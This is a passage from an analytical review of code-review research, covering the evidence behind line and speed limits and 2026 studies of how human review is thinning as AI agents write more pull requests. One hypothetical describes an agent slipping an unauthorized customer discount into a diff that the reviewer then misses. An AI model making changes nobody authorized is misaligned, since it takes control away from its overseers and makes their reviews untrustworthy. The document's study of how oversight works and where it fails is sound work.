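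This study is a better basis for a speed limit than the Cisco chart, but the developers in it were reviewing their own programs. They already knew what the code was supposed to do, whereas someone reading an agent's diff has to work that out first. A safe speed for self-review may therefore be too fast for reviewing an agent's code. The study is about review speed, so it doesn't support a limit of 400 lines per review.

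*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) found that time mattered more than size. The study analysed 340 formal reviews, including 101 code reviews, at the optical networking centre of the telecoms manufacturer Lucent in Nuremberg. Reviewers, usually three per review, prepared individually and then met to record the defects. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, excluding comments, and found 14 defects.

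Laitenberger and colleagues assumed that size could affect the number of defects found both directly, because more code offers more defects to find, and indirectly, because reviewers spend longer preparing for it. They estimated each link on a standardized scale, where 0.5 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the cause goes with an increase of half a standard deviation in the effect. For code, the link from preparation effort to defects found was 0.56. The direct link from size to defects found was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The link from size to preparation effort was 0.287, which gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (0.287 × 0.56). The total effect of size was therefore 0.29, about half that of preparation.

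Preparation effort here means total hours, so size does not appear on both sides of the comparison. Laitenberger and colleagues warn about this problem in earlier work on defect density. They also found that extra hours brought diminishing gains and that preparation time did not keep pace with size. Based on what they knew of the company's procedures, they suspected fatigue.

They assumed in their model that preparation leads reviewers to find defects and not the reverse, but a reviewer who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep reading. Total hours also rise with the number of reviewers, and the analysis could not separate the value of more people from the value of more time per person. More importantly for the 400-line rule, most of these reviews covered far more than 400 lines, so the study compares large reviews with even larger ones and can't show whether a 100-line diff gets a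 better review than a 1,000-line one.

### Larger changes yield more findings and more missed bugs

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) analysed email reviews of much smaller changes, with project medians between 11 and 35 lines. The six projects included Linux and the Apache web server. They did not record defects, so the researchers counted issues instead. Reviewers in these projects quote the diff and write remarks below the relevant lines, and each such interruption counted as one issue. An issue could be a defect, a question or a misunderstanding by the reviewer.

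Reviewers raised more issues in larger changes. The number of issues rose by 12% when the size of a change doubled from 17 to 34 lines. In the model, a 170-line change gets about 1.5 times as many issues as a 17-line one, but about 85% fewer per line. Neither the higher total nor the lower rate per line shows how effective reviewers are on large changes, because nobody knows how many defects the changes contained.

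How Rigby and colleagues selected reviews probably makes the per-line drop look steeper than it was. They left out every patch that nobody answered, from 3% of patches on Subversion to 66% on FreeBSD, and counted every remaining review as having at least one issue. If someone read a ten-line patch, found no problems and didn't reply, that patch is missing from the data, so small patches appear to have more issues than they did.

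The number of reviewers made a bigger difference than patch size, with twice as many reviewers raising 46% more issues. Some of that difference may arise because controversial patches attract more reviewers. Developers on these projects choose what to review, and they told the researchers in earlier interviews that they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it. Employees who have to clear a queue of pull requests may not have that choice.

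In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied what reviewers miss by tracing bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs. Their data covered 28,127 reviews from 2013 of changes to Mozilla's code, which includes the Firefox browser. For each fix, an algorithm called SZZ finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix removed. If that change predates the bug report, the algorithm counts it as the cause of the bug. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 54% of the reviews.

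Larger changes were more likely to contain a bug that reviewers missed. The published coefficient implies that doubling the number of lines raises the chance of a missed bug by about 7 percentage points, assuming the model used natural logarithms. Doubling the number of requests waiting for the reviewer raises it by about 1 point, and doubling the number of reviews that person has completed lowers it by about 1 point. Together, these factors explained only about 13% of the variation. Missed bugs were also more likely in changes that touched more files and less likely in changes that more developers had discussed.

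This comes closer to measuring missed defects than counting findings does, but it can't isolate the detection rate. In the earlier example with a constant detection rate of 60%, the chance that at least one defect gets through is 33% for the 100-line change and 86% for the 500-line one, if defects occur independently. Larger changes would therefore look much worse in the Mozilla data even if people reviewed them just as well.

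The 54% figure is also rough, and probably too high. Kononenko and colleagues checked 429 of the algorithm's candidates by hand and found that 9% were changes to formatting, comments or blank lines. The project's tracker did not separate bugs from requests for new features, so the researchers treated every linked change as a bug fix. They also excluded the largest 5% of changes, those above 650 lines. One of these imported an outside library of about 1.1 million lines. Excluding changes like that makes sense, but the cutoff leaves little evidence about very large diffs of new logic.

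### Fewer responses to larger changes

If people lose interest in long diffs, their responses should show some of that. Witter dos Santos and Nunes examined 8,329 reviews from a company developing an operating system for routers and switches. The records covered 201 developers in four cities over 72 weeks, starting in October 2014.

A smaller share of the invited reviewers took part when changes were larger, mainly when they exceeded 600 lines. Comments per 100 lines also fell as changes grew to about 600 lines, then levelled off. Reviews of changes of 601 to 800 lines took only about twice as many days as reviews of 61 to 80 lines, although they covered ten times as much code. Witter dos Santos and Nunes suggest that large patches intimidate people, who get little credit for the time they spend reviewing.

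The comment figures have the same flaw as defect density. Each vote counted as a comment, so one approval of a 20-line change registers as 5 comments per 100 lines, and one approval of a 400-line change registers as 0.25. Much of the decline could therefore come from reviewers casting the same vote on changes of different sizes.

The drop in participation is more convincing because it isn't calculated per line of code. Still, the company's tool automatically invited whoever had last changed the affected files. A large change tends to affect more files, so the tool may invite more people with only a slight connection to it. If some of them don't take part, the review may be no worse. The length of a review in days is also a poor measure of effort, since a change can wait in a queue for a week and then be reviewed in ten minutes.

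The number of comments may not be a good measure of review quality. In two of the four Mozilla datasets, reviews with more comments from the reviewer were slightly more likely to have missed a bug. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who comments a lot may be worried about the fix, in which case the comments would be a sign of difficult code. A drop in the proportion of useful comments is better evidence of weaker reviewing than a drop in the number of comments per line. Witter dos Santos and Nunes cite research by Bosu and colleagues, who found that in some projects the proportion of useful comments was 10% lower in changes to 40 files than in changes to a single file.

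### Most changes made in review don't affect behaviour

In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied what reviews change in the code. They compared each version of the code under review with the next and classified more than 1,400 changes by hand. They had considered over 30 projects that claimed to review their code, but found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules.

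Across three samples from these projects, between 69% and 81% of the changes concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and modify the code later. Edits to code comments were the largest category, at about 20% of all changes, and renaming variables and functions accounted for about 10%. Around a quarter of the changes were functional, meaning they altered what the software did. Earlier studies of reviews by companies and students had found similar proportions. When a change could count as either maintainability or functional, Beller and colleagues classed it as functional, so their method did not understate the functional share.

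These figures are a reason to be cautious about using review to audit behaviour. For example, the owner of the online shop might review the agent's longer diff, object to the new name `order_value`, ask for a comment on the loyalty rates and approve the next version without noticing that five-year customers now get a discount. That review would count as substantive and would improve the code, but it would miss the unauthorized change.

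The number of comments or corrections in a review tells us little about whether anyone checked the code's behaviour. Authors usually test their code before submitting it, so there may be few functional defects left to find. A reviewer can also check the logic thoroughly, find nothing wrong and comment on a name. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers give only a quarter of their attention to behaviour. Clearer code also helps later oversight, because the next reviewer can more easily work out what it does.

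They also affect how to read the Cisco results, since that study counted every change prompted by a review as a defect. If its mix of defects was the same as in Beller and colleagues, only about 8 of the 32 defects per thousand lines would have concerned behaviour. Reviewers may also comment on minor style issues in a 50-line change but only on serious problems in an 800-line one. Defect density would then fall with size even if they caught just as many functional bugs per line. None of these studies tested that possibility.

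In a further analysis of 973 ConQAT tasks, larger changes did lead to more corrections, with about 30% more for each additional 100 changed lines and about 5% more for each additional file. The reviewer's identity made no detectable difference. As with the email reviews, a larger change gives people more to correct.

### Which parts of the advice are measured

In the Cisco study, reviewers found fewer defects per line as changes grew and as they read faster. Other records also show less feedback per line on larger changes, though part of the decline in each case comes from dividing by size. The specific limits are more a matter of judgement. Rigby and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, which by definition has no threshold, and at the router company the decline in comments stopped at about 600 lines. If attention failed at 400 lines, the router company's data should show some sign of it there.

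The Cisco report gives more than one set of numbers. Its conclusions set the limit at 200 lines and the maximum at 400, but its "single best piece of advice", as Conley quotes it, is to review 100 to 300 lines in 30 to 60 minutes and to spend at least five minutes on even a single line. The AgileConnection article derives the one-hour limit partly from the limits on size and speed, reasoning that someone who should read at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, should stop after an hour. This calculation combines two rules of thumb and is not a new measurement, though the article also refers to other research on concentration.

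A presentation from NDIA, the American defence industry association, draws its advice on speed from a separate source. It refers to "classic industry guidelines" under which efficient reviewers cover about 200 lines an hour, less than half the 500 at the top of the Cisco range. A team could cite an authority for either speed, but a 400-line diff would take two hours at 200 lines an hour and 48 minutes at 500.

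Later marketing material makes stronger claims. A SmartBear white paper says that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. Reviews at Lucent, mostly of well over 400 lines of code, found an average of 7 defects per thousand lines, so the claim does not hold for reviews in general. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says the Cisco study found a 70–90% yield for reviews that stay within the limits. If yield means the share of defects found, the study could not have measured it, because it had no count of missed defects.

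The Lucent data on hours and research on self-review support the advice to give reviewers enough time. Any particular line limit has weaker support. A 400-line limit may still be a useful convention, because it gives authors a reason to divide their work and reviewers a reason to send a change back. But these records don't show that a reviewer who can handle 390 lines will fail at 410, or that a diff of 150 lines is safe.

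## What company and open-source data show about AI-written changes

The records from Cisco, Lucent and Mozilla predate coding agents. Newer data come from companies that write much of their code with AI and from open-source projects that receive pull requests from agents. The most detailed company study is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which Hao He and five colleagues published in July 2026.

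### A company that doubled its output

The company sells customer-support software and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers could use the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code with no cap on spending. The researchers received records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used the tools each month.

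The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters had already been submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. To estimate what would have happened anyway, the study used colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting, while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be a 25% increase, from 24 to 30. The comparison covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never adopted the tools.

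The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' preferred model, starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain reached 46% at the level of use seen in April 2026. The rest of the increase was part of a company-wide rise. Two other methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. Their estimates were smaller than the basic model's, and neither was significant at the 5% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

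The pull requests also grew. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and the share with 500 or more rose from 10% to 14%. The researchers looked at size mainly to check whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, and these figures suggest they hadn't. The number of files per pull request hardly changed, so the extra lines may partly reflect wordier code.

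It is less clear that AI made the pull requests larger. In the basic model, a developer's pull requests grew by about 32% after they adopted AI. In a model that also controlled for month-to-month changes affecting everyone, the increase was about 12% and only borderline significant.

The average also grew much less than the median. Dividing the published monthly lines per developer by the monthly pull requests gives about 247 lines per pull request before the mandate and 288 in April 2026, an increase of 16%, compared with a 105.9% increase in lines per diff at Meta. A few very large changes dominate the average, and those did not grow much. The typical change grew more, to 61 lines, but that is still much closer to the small diff in the experiment by Baum and colleagues than to either of the large ones. The experiment doesn't show how much detection suffers between 35 and 61 lines. For reviewers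 at this company, the number of diffs changed more than their length.

### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table gives the published shares of pull requests that received each kind of review. The last two columns combine those shares with the growth in volume to estimate how many pull requests received each kind of review for every 100 at the earlier level. These estimates are rough because the shares and volumes may not start from exactly the same months.

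| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Substantive review | about 39% | about 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% | 19 | 260 |

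The share of pull requests with a substantive review nearly halved, but the number of such reviews rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. So reviewers seem to have kept commenting about as much as before, with the additional pull requests approved silently or left to software.

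Unlike the estimates of output, the review shares are simple company-wide trends with no comparison group. Some of the decline also came from company policy, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The shares don't show which changes went unread by people. Little may have been lost if the company picked low-risk changes for this route, but a good deal may have been lost if it chose based on which queue was longest.

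Waiting times give some idea of the pressure on reviewers. Before volume rose sharply, 90% of merged pull requests that got a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. This 90th-percentile time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. The company got faster overall because fewer changes got a substantive review, and those that did still took longer than before.

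### AI-authored and other pull requests compared

The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. Almost none had the label at the start of the study, and about 90% had it at the end. After the mandate, the median labelled pull request changed 66 lines and the median unlabelled one changed 41. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, the labelled ones changed about 56% more lines.

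When the researchers also adjusted the review outcomes for the number of lines and files, labelled pull requests still took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, and 22% longer from the first commit to the merge. These pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers think that reviewers engaged more with this code and that authors did not have to redo more of it.

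That is plausible, but the 20% is elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was looking at the diff. The labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that line and file counts don't measure. Still, longer diffs alone are unlikely to explain the delay, because the comparison adjusts for size.

At this company, labelled pull requests were also just as likely to get a human review as unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month. Human review became less common for both.

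### Merges, reverts and later fixes

If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, signs might appear after the merge. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and labelled pull requests were merged as often as others. They give this little weight as evidence of quality, because a merge shows only that a change passed review, and review at this company had become more automated and less detailed.

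Reverts are more informative because they come later. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8.

The researchers warn that rising volume lowers the revert share. Suppose that 5% of pull requests always turn out badly and that the team reverts them two months later. If the team submits 100 pull requests in January and 200 in March, the five reverts in March make up only 2.5% of that month's total, even though 5% still turn out badly. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. The revert share also doesn't measure outages or code that has become harder to maintain.

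AI-labelled pull requests in the study were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This result reflects how often developers used AI to write reverts and doesn't measure how often they had to revert AI-written code.

The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of a labelled pull request than within a week of an unlabelled one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the most likely explanation is that people who had just used AI were busier in general. The researchers had no data on which files a later fix touched, so they could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

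Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Without access to the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones. Some of the growth may not be real, because pull requests were classified partly by title and AI tools write more regular titles. The researchers see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out problems that take longer to appear. They also regard the company as a favourable case for AI because it has an unlimited tool budget and many new repositories.

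### Slower reviews at 655 firms

A much larger study suggests that review elsewhere has become slower and more demanding. Chen and Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, used data from Jellyfish, a platform that software companies use to monitor their engineering work. They distinguished AI assistants, which complete code that a person is mostly writing, from agents, which write and submit code from a prompt. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they dated each firm's adoption from measurements of its AI use and GitHub activity. They then compared firms before and after adoption, using the differences in when they adopted.

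Chen and Stratton's working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its figures have changed. Press reports in October, including UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, described a version with data up to March 2026. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November, and Woodruff (2026) summarized the new results in his newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table shows the effects of adopting agents.

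| | October version (UA.News) | November version (Woodruff) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | over 700 | 655 |
| Work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed in the issue tracker | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
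| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Pull requests with requested corrections | share nearly doubled | no figure given |

The effects could be larger in the November data because they run five months longer, so firms had more time to learn to use agents and had newer models for part of that time. But the set of firms also changed, and the two figures for review time end at different points. Woodruff gives no reason for the changes, and the published numbers don't show how much each difference contributed. The two versions' results on completed work are closer than they look, since a small gain can easily be statistically insignificant in one sample and borderline in another.

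According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average review time in the October version rose by 3.45 days, from 7.03 to 10.48. In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to pick them up. The review itself also took 58.5% longer once it had begun, which a longer queue alone would not explain.

Longer diffs don't seem to be the main reason for the delay either. If lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%. The October figures give nearly the same result. The comparison is rough because it combines two separate estimates, and the typical pull request may have grown more than the average, as it did at the customer-support company. But a 6% increase in length probably doesn't explain a 56% increase in review time. The number of pull requests and the quality of their code are more plausible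 causes.

The doubling in requested corrections suggests that AI-written code is of lower quality, and TechRadar reports that Chen and Stratton think it needs substantially more correction. But the share would also rise, with no change in quality, if reviewers asked for changes in AI-written code that they would have let pass from a colleague. The October reports also give no starting level, and a doubling from 5% of pull requests would add much less work than a doubling from 30%.

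Firms moved people into reviewing to cope. Woodruff reports an estimated 43.4% increase in review labour and a 22.7% fall in coding labour. This shift may have a limit, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a firm can't quickly hire people with that knowledge. In the October version, 80% of firms had some form of automated review, but AI agents wrote about 23% of review comments.

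In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) attribute a similar gap between code and finished software to human bottlenecks. They estimate that AI and human effort substitute poorly for each other, so much faster coding helps less while people still have to do the other steps. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

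### Harder reading or rubber stamps

Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading the November paper, because the typical firm in its data seemed to respond by "reading harder". He now sees the slowdown as a sign that reviewers are catching problems and sending code back. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, which is consistent with this view. Woodruff adds that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for data on outages.

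The customer-support company's data look more like his original claim. Silent approvals multiplied, and almost a third of changes got no human review. One explanation is that the company used AI more heavily than most firms, with about 90% of its pull requests coming from AI by the end. But comments per pull request and silent approvals can also rise together at the same company, because an average doesn't show how unevenly comments are distributed. Suppose four out of ten pull requests get two comments each, for an average of 0.8. If two out of ten later get six comments each, the average rises to 1.2, but the number of pull requests approved without a comment also rises, from six to eight.

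Something like this seems to have happened at the customer-support company. In the researchers' model of individual developers, the average number of human comments per pull request rose after the mandate, while the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell. The number of changes that nobody discusses could therefore be growing without showing in Chen and Stratton's average. The share of pull requests that merged without a human comment would help settle this, but the published summaries of their study don't include it.

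The study also suggests how much firms could gain from faster review. In a simulation that Woodruff describes, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues as it does now, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. He worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by raising the threshold for automatic approval, which would shorten reported review times just as real improvements would.

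### Who reviews agents' pull requests on GitHub

In public repositories, researchers can read the review comments themselves. Two 2026 studies used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that labels the ones from AI agents, and included only repositories with at least about 100 GitHub stars. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation.

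Some human comments in a review direct agents or other tools instead of evaluating the code. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments using text patterns, which agreed with manual labels in 96.5% of the 800 comments they checked. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. They labeled the remaining 65% "human review".

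Even the human review category overstates how much evaluation took place, because it contains every comment the patterns did not match, including "lgtm", "thanks" and requests to merge. Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from real feedback but could not do so reliably. Since agents wrote about 72% of all review comments, the human review category makes up only 18% of the total, and evaluation by people must make up less than that.

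This is also a problem for defining a substantive review as one with a human-written comment, because a person who types "@copilot fix the tests" may not have read the diff. If developers at the customer-support company instructed their agents the same way, the 21% of its pull requests counted as substantively reviewed would include some whose reviews contained no evaluation.

The GitHub figure of 16% is more comparable to the company's 21% than to the 68% of its pull requests that had a human review. The 68% includes silent approvals, whereas Duma and colleagues treated any pull request without comments as unreviewed.

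### The same repositories, with human and AI authors

A low level of human review could be due to the projects rather than the agents. Duma and colleagues therefore compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human-authored ones in the same repositories. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human-authored ones. The 30.1% is nearly twice the share for agent pull requests in the full sample, so the rate depends heavily on which repositories are sampled.

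In those reviews, 26% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests were instructions to agents, compared with 2% on human-authored ones. Of the reviewed pull requests, 8% of the agent-authored ones had reviews only from people, compared with 25% of the human-authored ones. Dividing the published comment counts by the number of pull requests gives about 43 comments in the human review category for every 100 agent-authored pull requests and 74 for every 100 human-authored ones.

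So people took part in reviews of agents' work as often, but left fewer comments that could count as evaluation. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for size or complexity, and if the agents' changes were simpler, there may have been less to discuss. Reviewers who would explain a problem to a colleague might also just tell an agent to fix it, which could account for some of the missing discussion. Writing the instruction "handle the empty list too" requires as much understanding of the code as writing a paragraph of feedback, but the study's categories don't distinguish such an instruction from one that only asks for another test run.

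### Size as a predictor of review effort

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, asked whether the agent pull requests that take the most work to review can be identified in advance. They studied 33,707 agent pull requests from 2,807 repositories and measured effort as the number of reviews and comments. This total includes bot messages, but excluding them changed the classification of only about 1% of pull requests. The correlation between effort and size was about 0.6.

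They then tried to identify the fifth of pull requests with the highest effort. One model used only the number of changed lines. When they trained it on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, it ranked a pull request from this group above one from outside it 93% of the time. On unseen repositories, the figure fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A fuller model, with information such as file types and description length, reached 96% on later pull requests and 83% on unseen repositories.

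Dao and colleagues attribute the drop for size alone to confounding over time. Differences between projects and agents may also contribute. If one agent makes small changes for users who merge them without discussion, and another makes large ones in projects that discuss everything, size will predict effort across the whole dataset even if it has little effect within any one project. Size is clearly related to the amount of discussion, but a maintainer with no history of agent pull requests could not rely on it alone.

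Comment counts also understate effort when a maintainer spends an hour reading 500 lines and finds nothing to say. Nor does the correlation show whether effort rises in proportion to size. In earlier data on human-written changes, larger changes got more comments in total but fewer per line, and the same could be true here.

Dao and colleagues also found that 28.3% of the agent pull requests merged within a minute of opening. The median one changed 68 lines. A person seeing such a diff for the first time would have to read more than 4,000 lines an hour to finish before the merge, over three times the fastest average rate in the experiment by Baum and colleagues. Reviewers therefore either did not read these changes properly or had read them before the pull request was opened.

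The second possibility deserves some weight because nearly all of the instant merges came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. About 43% of its pull requests merged within a minute, compared with 3% or less for Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Codex users may have looked over the change in the agent's own interface and opened a pull request only once they were satisfied. Because Codex also accounts for about 65% of the sample, the instant merges could make up almost half of the pull requests in which Duma and colleagues found no review. Their 61% may therefore partly reflect how people used one product. Both samples are also fairly old for this field, since researchers first described AIDev in July 2025.

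### Why thinner review may not mean lower detection

In these studies, people commented on a smaller share of changes at one company, and software produced much of the recorded review on GitHub. The researchers didn't know how many defects the pull requests contained, so they couldn't calculate whether reviewers found a smaller share of them. Reviewers may have read some changes carefully and approved them without commenting, and the changes they skipped may have been the ones least likely to contain a bug.

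Steady revert rates don't show that human reviewers are still catching defects at the same rate, either. In an invented example, 100 pull requests contain 20 defects, of which people find 12 (60%) and 8 escape. The company then adds an automated reviewer that removes 10 defects before anyone looks. If people now find only 2 of the remaining 10, their detection rate has dropped to 20%, but 8 defects still escape and the number of reverts stays the same. Someone tracking only reverts would miss that the company now depends on the automated reviewer.

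An increase in requested corrections is just as ambiguous. Suppose human reviewers find 12 of the 20 defects in every 100 pull requests. If the number of defects doubles to 40 and they find 16, they request a third more corrections and their reviews take longer, but the share they catch falls from 60% to 40% and the number that escape rises from 8 to 24. Chen and Stratton's finding on bug reports is some evidence against such a large increase, though only for bugs that somebody noticed and reported.

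A company could separate these possibilities by planting defects in a sample of its own pull requests, counting how many its reviewers catch, and removing the rest before release. It could also trace later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, as Kononenko and colleagues did at Mozilla, and compare changes that had a substantive review with similar ones that had only a silent approval. The customer-support company's records lacked the file-level data needed for this tracing.

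## What reviewers report

Company records show how often reviewers comment and how long changes wait, but not how carefully reviewers read them. Reviewers can describe their workload and attention, but they can't report the bugs they missed. They can also misjudge what affects them, as most participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues misjudged the effect of file position. Surveys are therefore better evidence of how reviewers work than of what share of bugs they find.

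Newman and colleagues studied reviewers at a large multinational software company in 2026. They don't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. They interviewed 24 developers, choosing 17 mainly for their heavy review load and the other seven mostly to cover more ways of using AI in review. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 people chosen at random from those who had recently commented on code at the company. They received 2,590 usable responses (9%), some incomplete.

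About 40% of the survey's respondents answered questions about review problems and ways of dealing with them, and the rest answered questions about using AI for review. Only people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding were asked to compare the periods before and after it, and each saw only some of those questions. Most of the before-and-after figures below therefore come from about 240 to 320 people. The figures also depend on memory, and people who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

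### From lines to design

Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Newman and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this shift. AI can enable it by clearing up style problems and simple defects before a person looks, so the reviewer is free to think about design. A heavier load can also force it, because reviewers with too much code to read have to skip some of it. One software architect told them, "I need to pick what I'll focus on."

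The distinction comes from the interviews. A survey respondent could agree for either reason, so the 71% doesn't show how common each reason is. The difference matters for oversight because in the first case software has checked the details that the person skips, while in the second perhaps nobody has.

Other answers suggest that AI review misses some details. In the branch on AI use, 54% of respondents said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. In the other branch, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often.

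Some design work has also moved into review. Interviewees said authors now use AI to build a prototype quickly instead of discussing the design first, so reviewers may see the design for the first time in the pull request. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors discuss design with them less in advance. Most respondents (56%) said they spend more effort checking that a pull request solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

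### Size and volume

Newman and colleagues asked about size and volume separately. On size, they asked how often a pull request "had a changeset that was too large or touched too many files". On volume, they asked whether people had found it difficult over the past six weeks to keep up with the "volume and pace of code" they were expected or wanted to review, and 62% agreed while 18% disagreed. Keeping up was harder than before authors used AI, according to 56%, while 22% said it was easier.

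The table shows respondents' answers about size and several other problems. The first column of figures gives the share who had each problem at least half the time.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request too large or touching too many files | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
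| Additional time needed because the author had not explained the change well | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Problems the author should have caught | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| Code that looked correct but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Pull request for something that seemed unimportant or unnecessary | 26% | 38% | 25% |
| Author unable to explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
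| Author's response did not address the reviewer's comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The change was not statistically significant for problems the author should have caught, and only borderline for unnecessary pull requests.

Oversized pull requests showed the largest increase of the 21 problems in the survey. But reviewers may encounter them more often because they review more pull requests, even if the typical one is no longer than before. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the number of pull requests grew much more than their length. Reviewers with less time may also call a diff too large when they would once have found it manageable. The volume question is similarly ambiguous, because a lot of code can mean many pull requests or a few long ones.

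The published results also don't show whether people who saw more oversized diffs reviewed less thoroughly. Some interviewees did connect the two. One said large reviews were hard because "you have to build all this context around what's changing". This fits Baum and colleagues' suggestion that memory limits what reviewers can find, but it doesn't show how many more bugs reviewers miss in large reviews.

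A smaller survey suggests that the pressure is not limited to one company. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruiting them through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number needing review. About half (51.0%) said they were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-written pull request if the author had not clearly divided it up, and 64.9% said the same of vague, generic descriptions. So some reviewers may review a large diff late or not at all, which is a different problem from missing more of its defects during a careful review. Because the respondents chose to take part, the percentages may not hold for reviewers in general.

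### Fatigue

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". Another said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewers may miss defects because they can't keep enough in mind or because they stop trying. Their reports of lost patience and pressure to hurry suggest reduced effort. But the survey combined patience and focus in a single question, so its answers don't distinguish reviewers who no longer want to read closely from those who try but can't concentrate.

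### Authors who don't know their own code

Several interviewees complained that authors submit code they have not read. "These days, they don't look at the code they're producing," one said. The survey did not cover this directly. On the closest question, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change when asked, and 26% said this happened less often.

Other answers were less negative about authors. Respondents saw no clear change in how often they found problems the author should have caught. They said authors left comments unaddressed less often than before, and they less often felt that authors didn't respect their time. Newman and colleagues note that the interviewees were senior developers with heavy review loads, and that some worked in old codebases where AI performs poorly. The survey therefore supports the complaint that authors understand their changes less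 well, but not that they have become careless in every respect.

When an author can't explain the code, the reviewer has to work out its purpose alone. In the other survey, 41.8% said that before reviewing an AI-written pull request, they required evidence that a known person would maintain the code. That person may not have read the code, but the reviewer has someone to question.

### Changes nobody asked for

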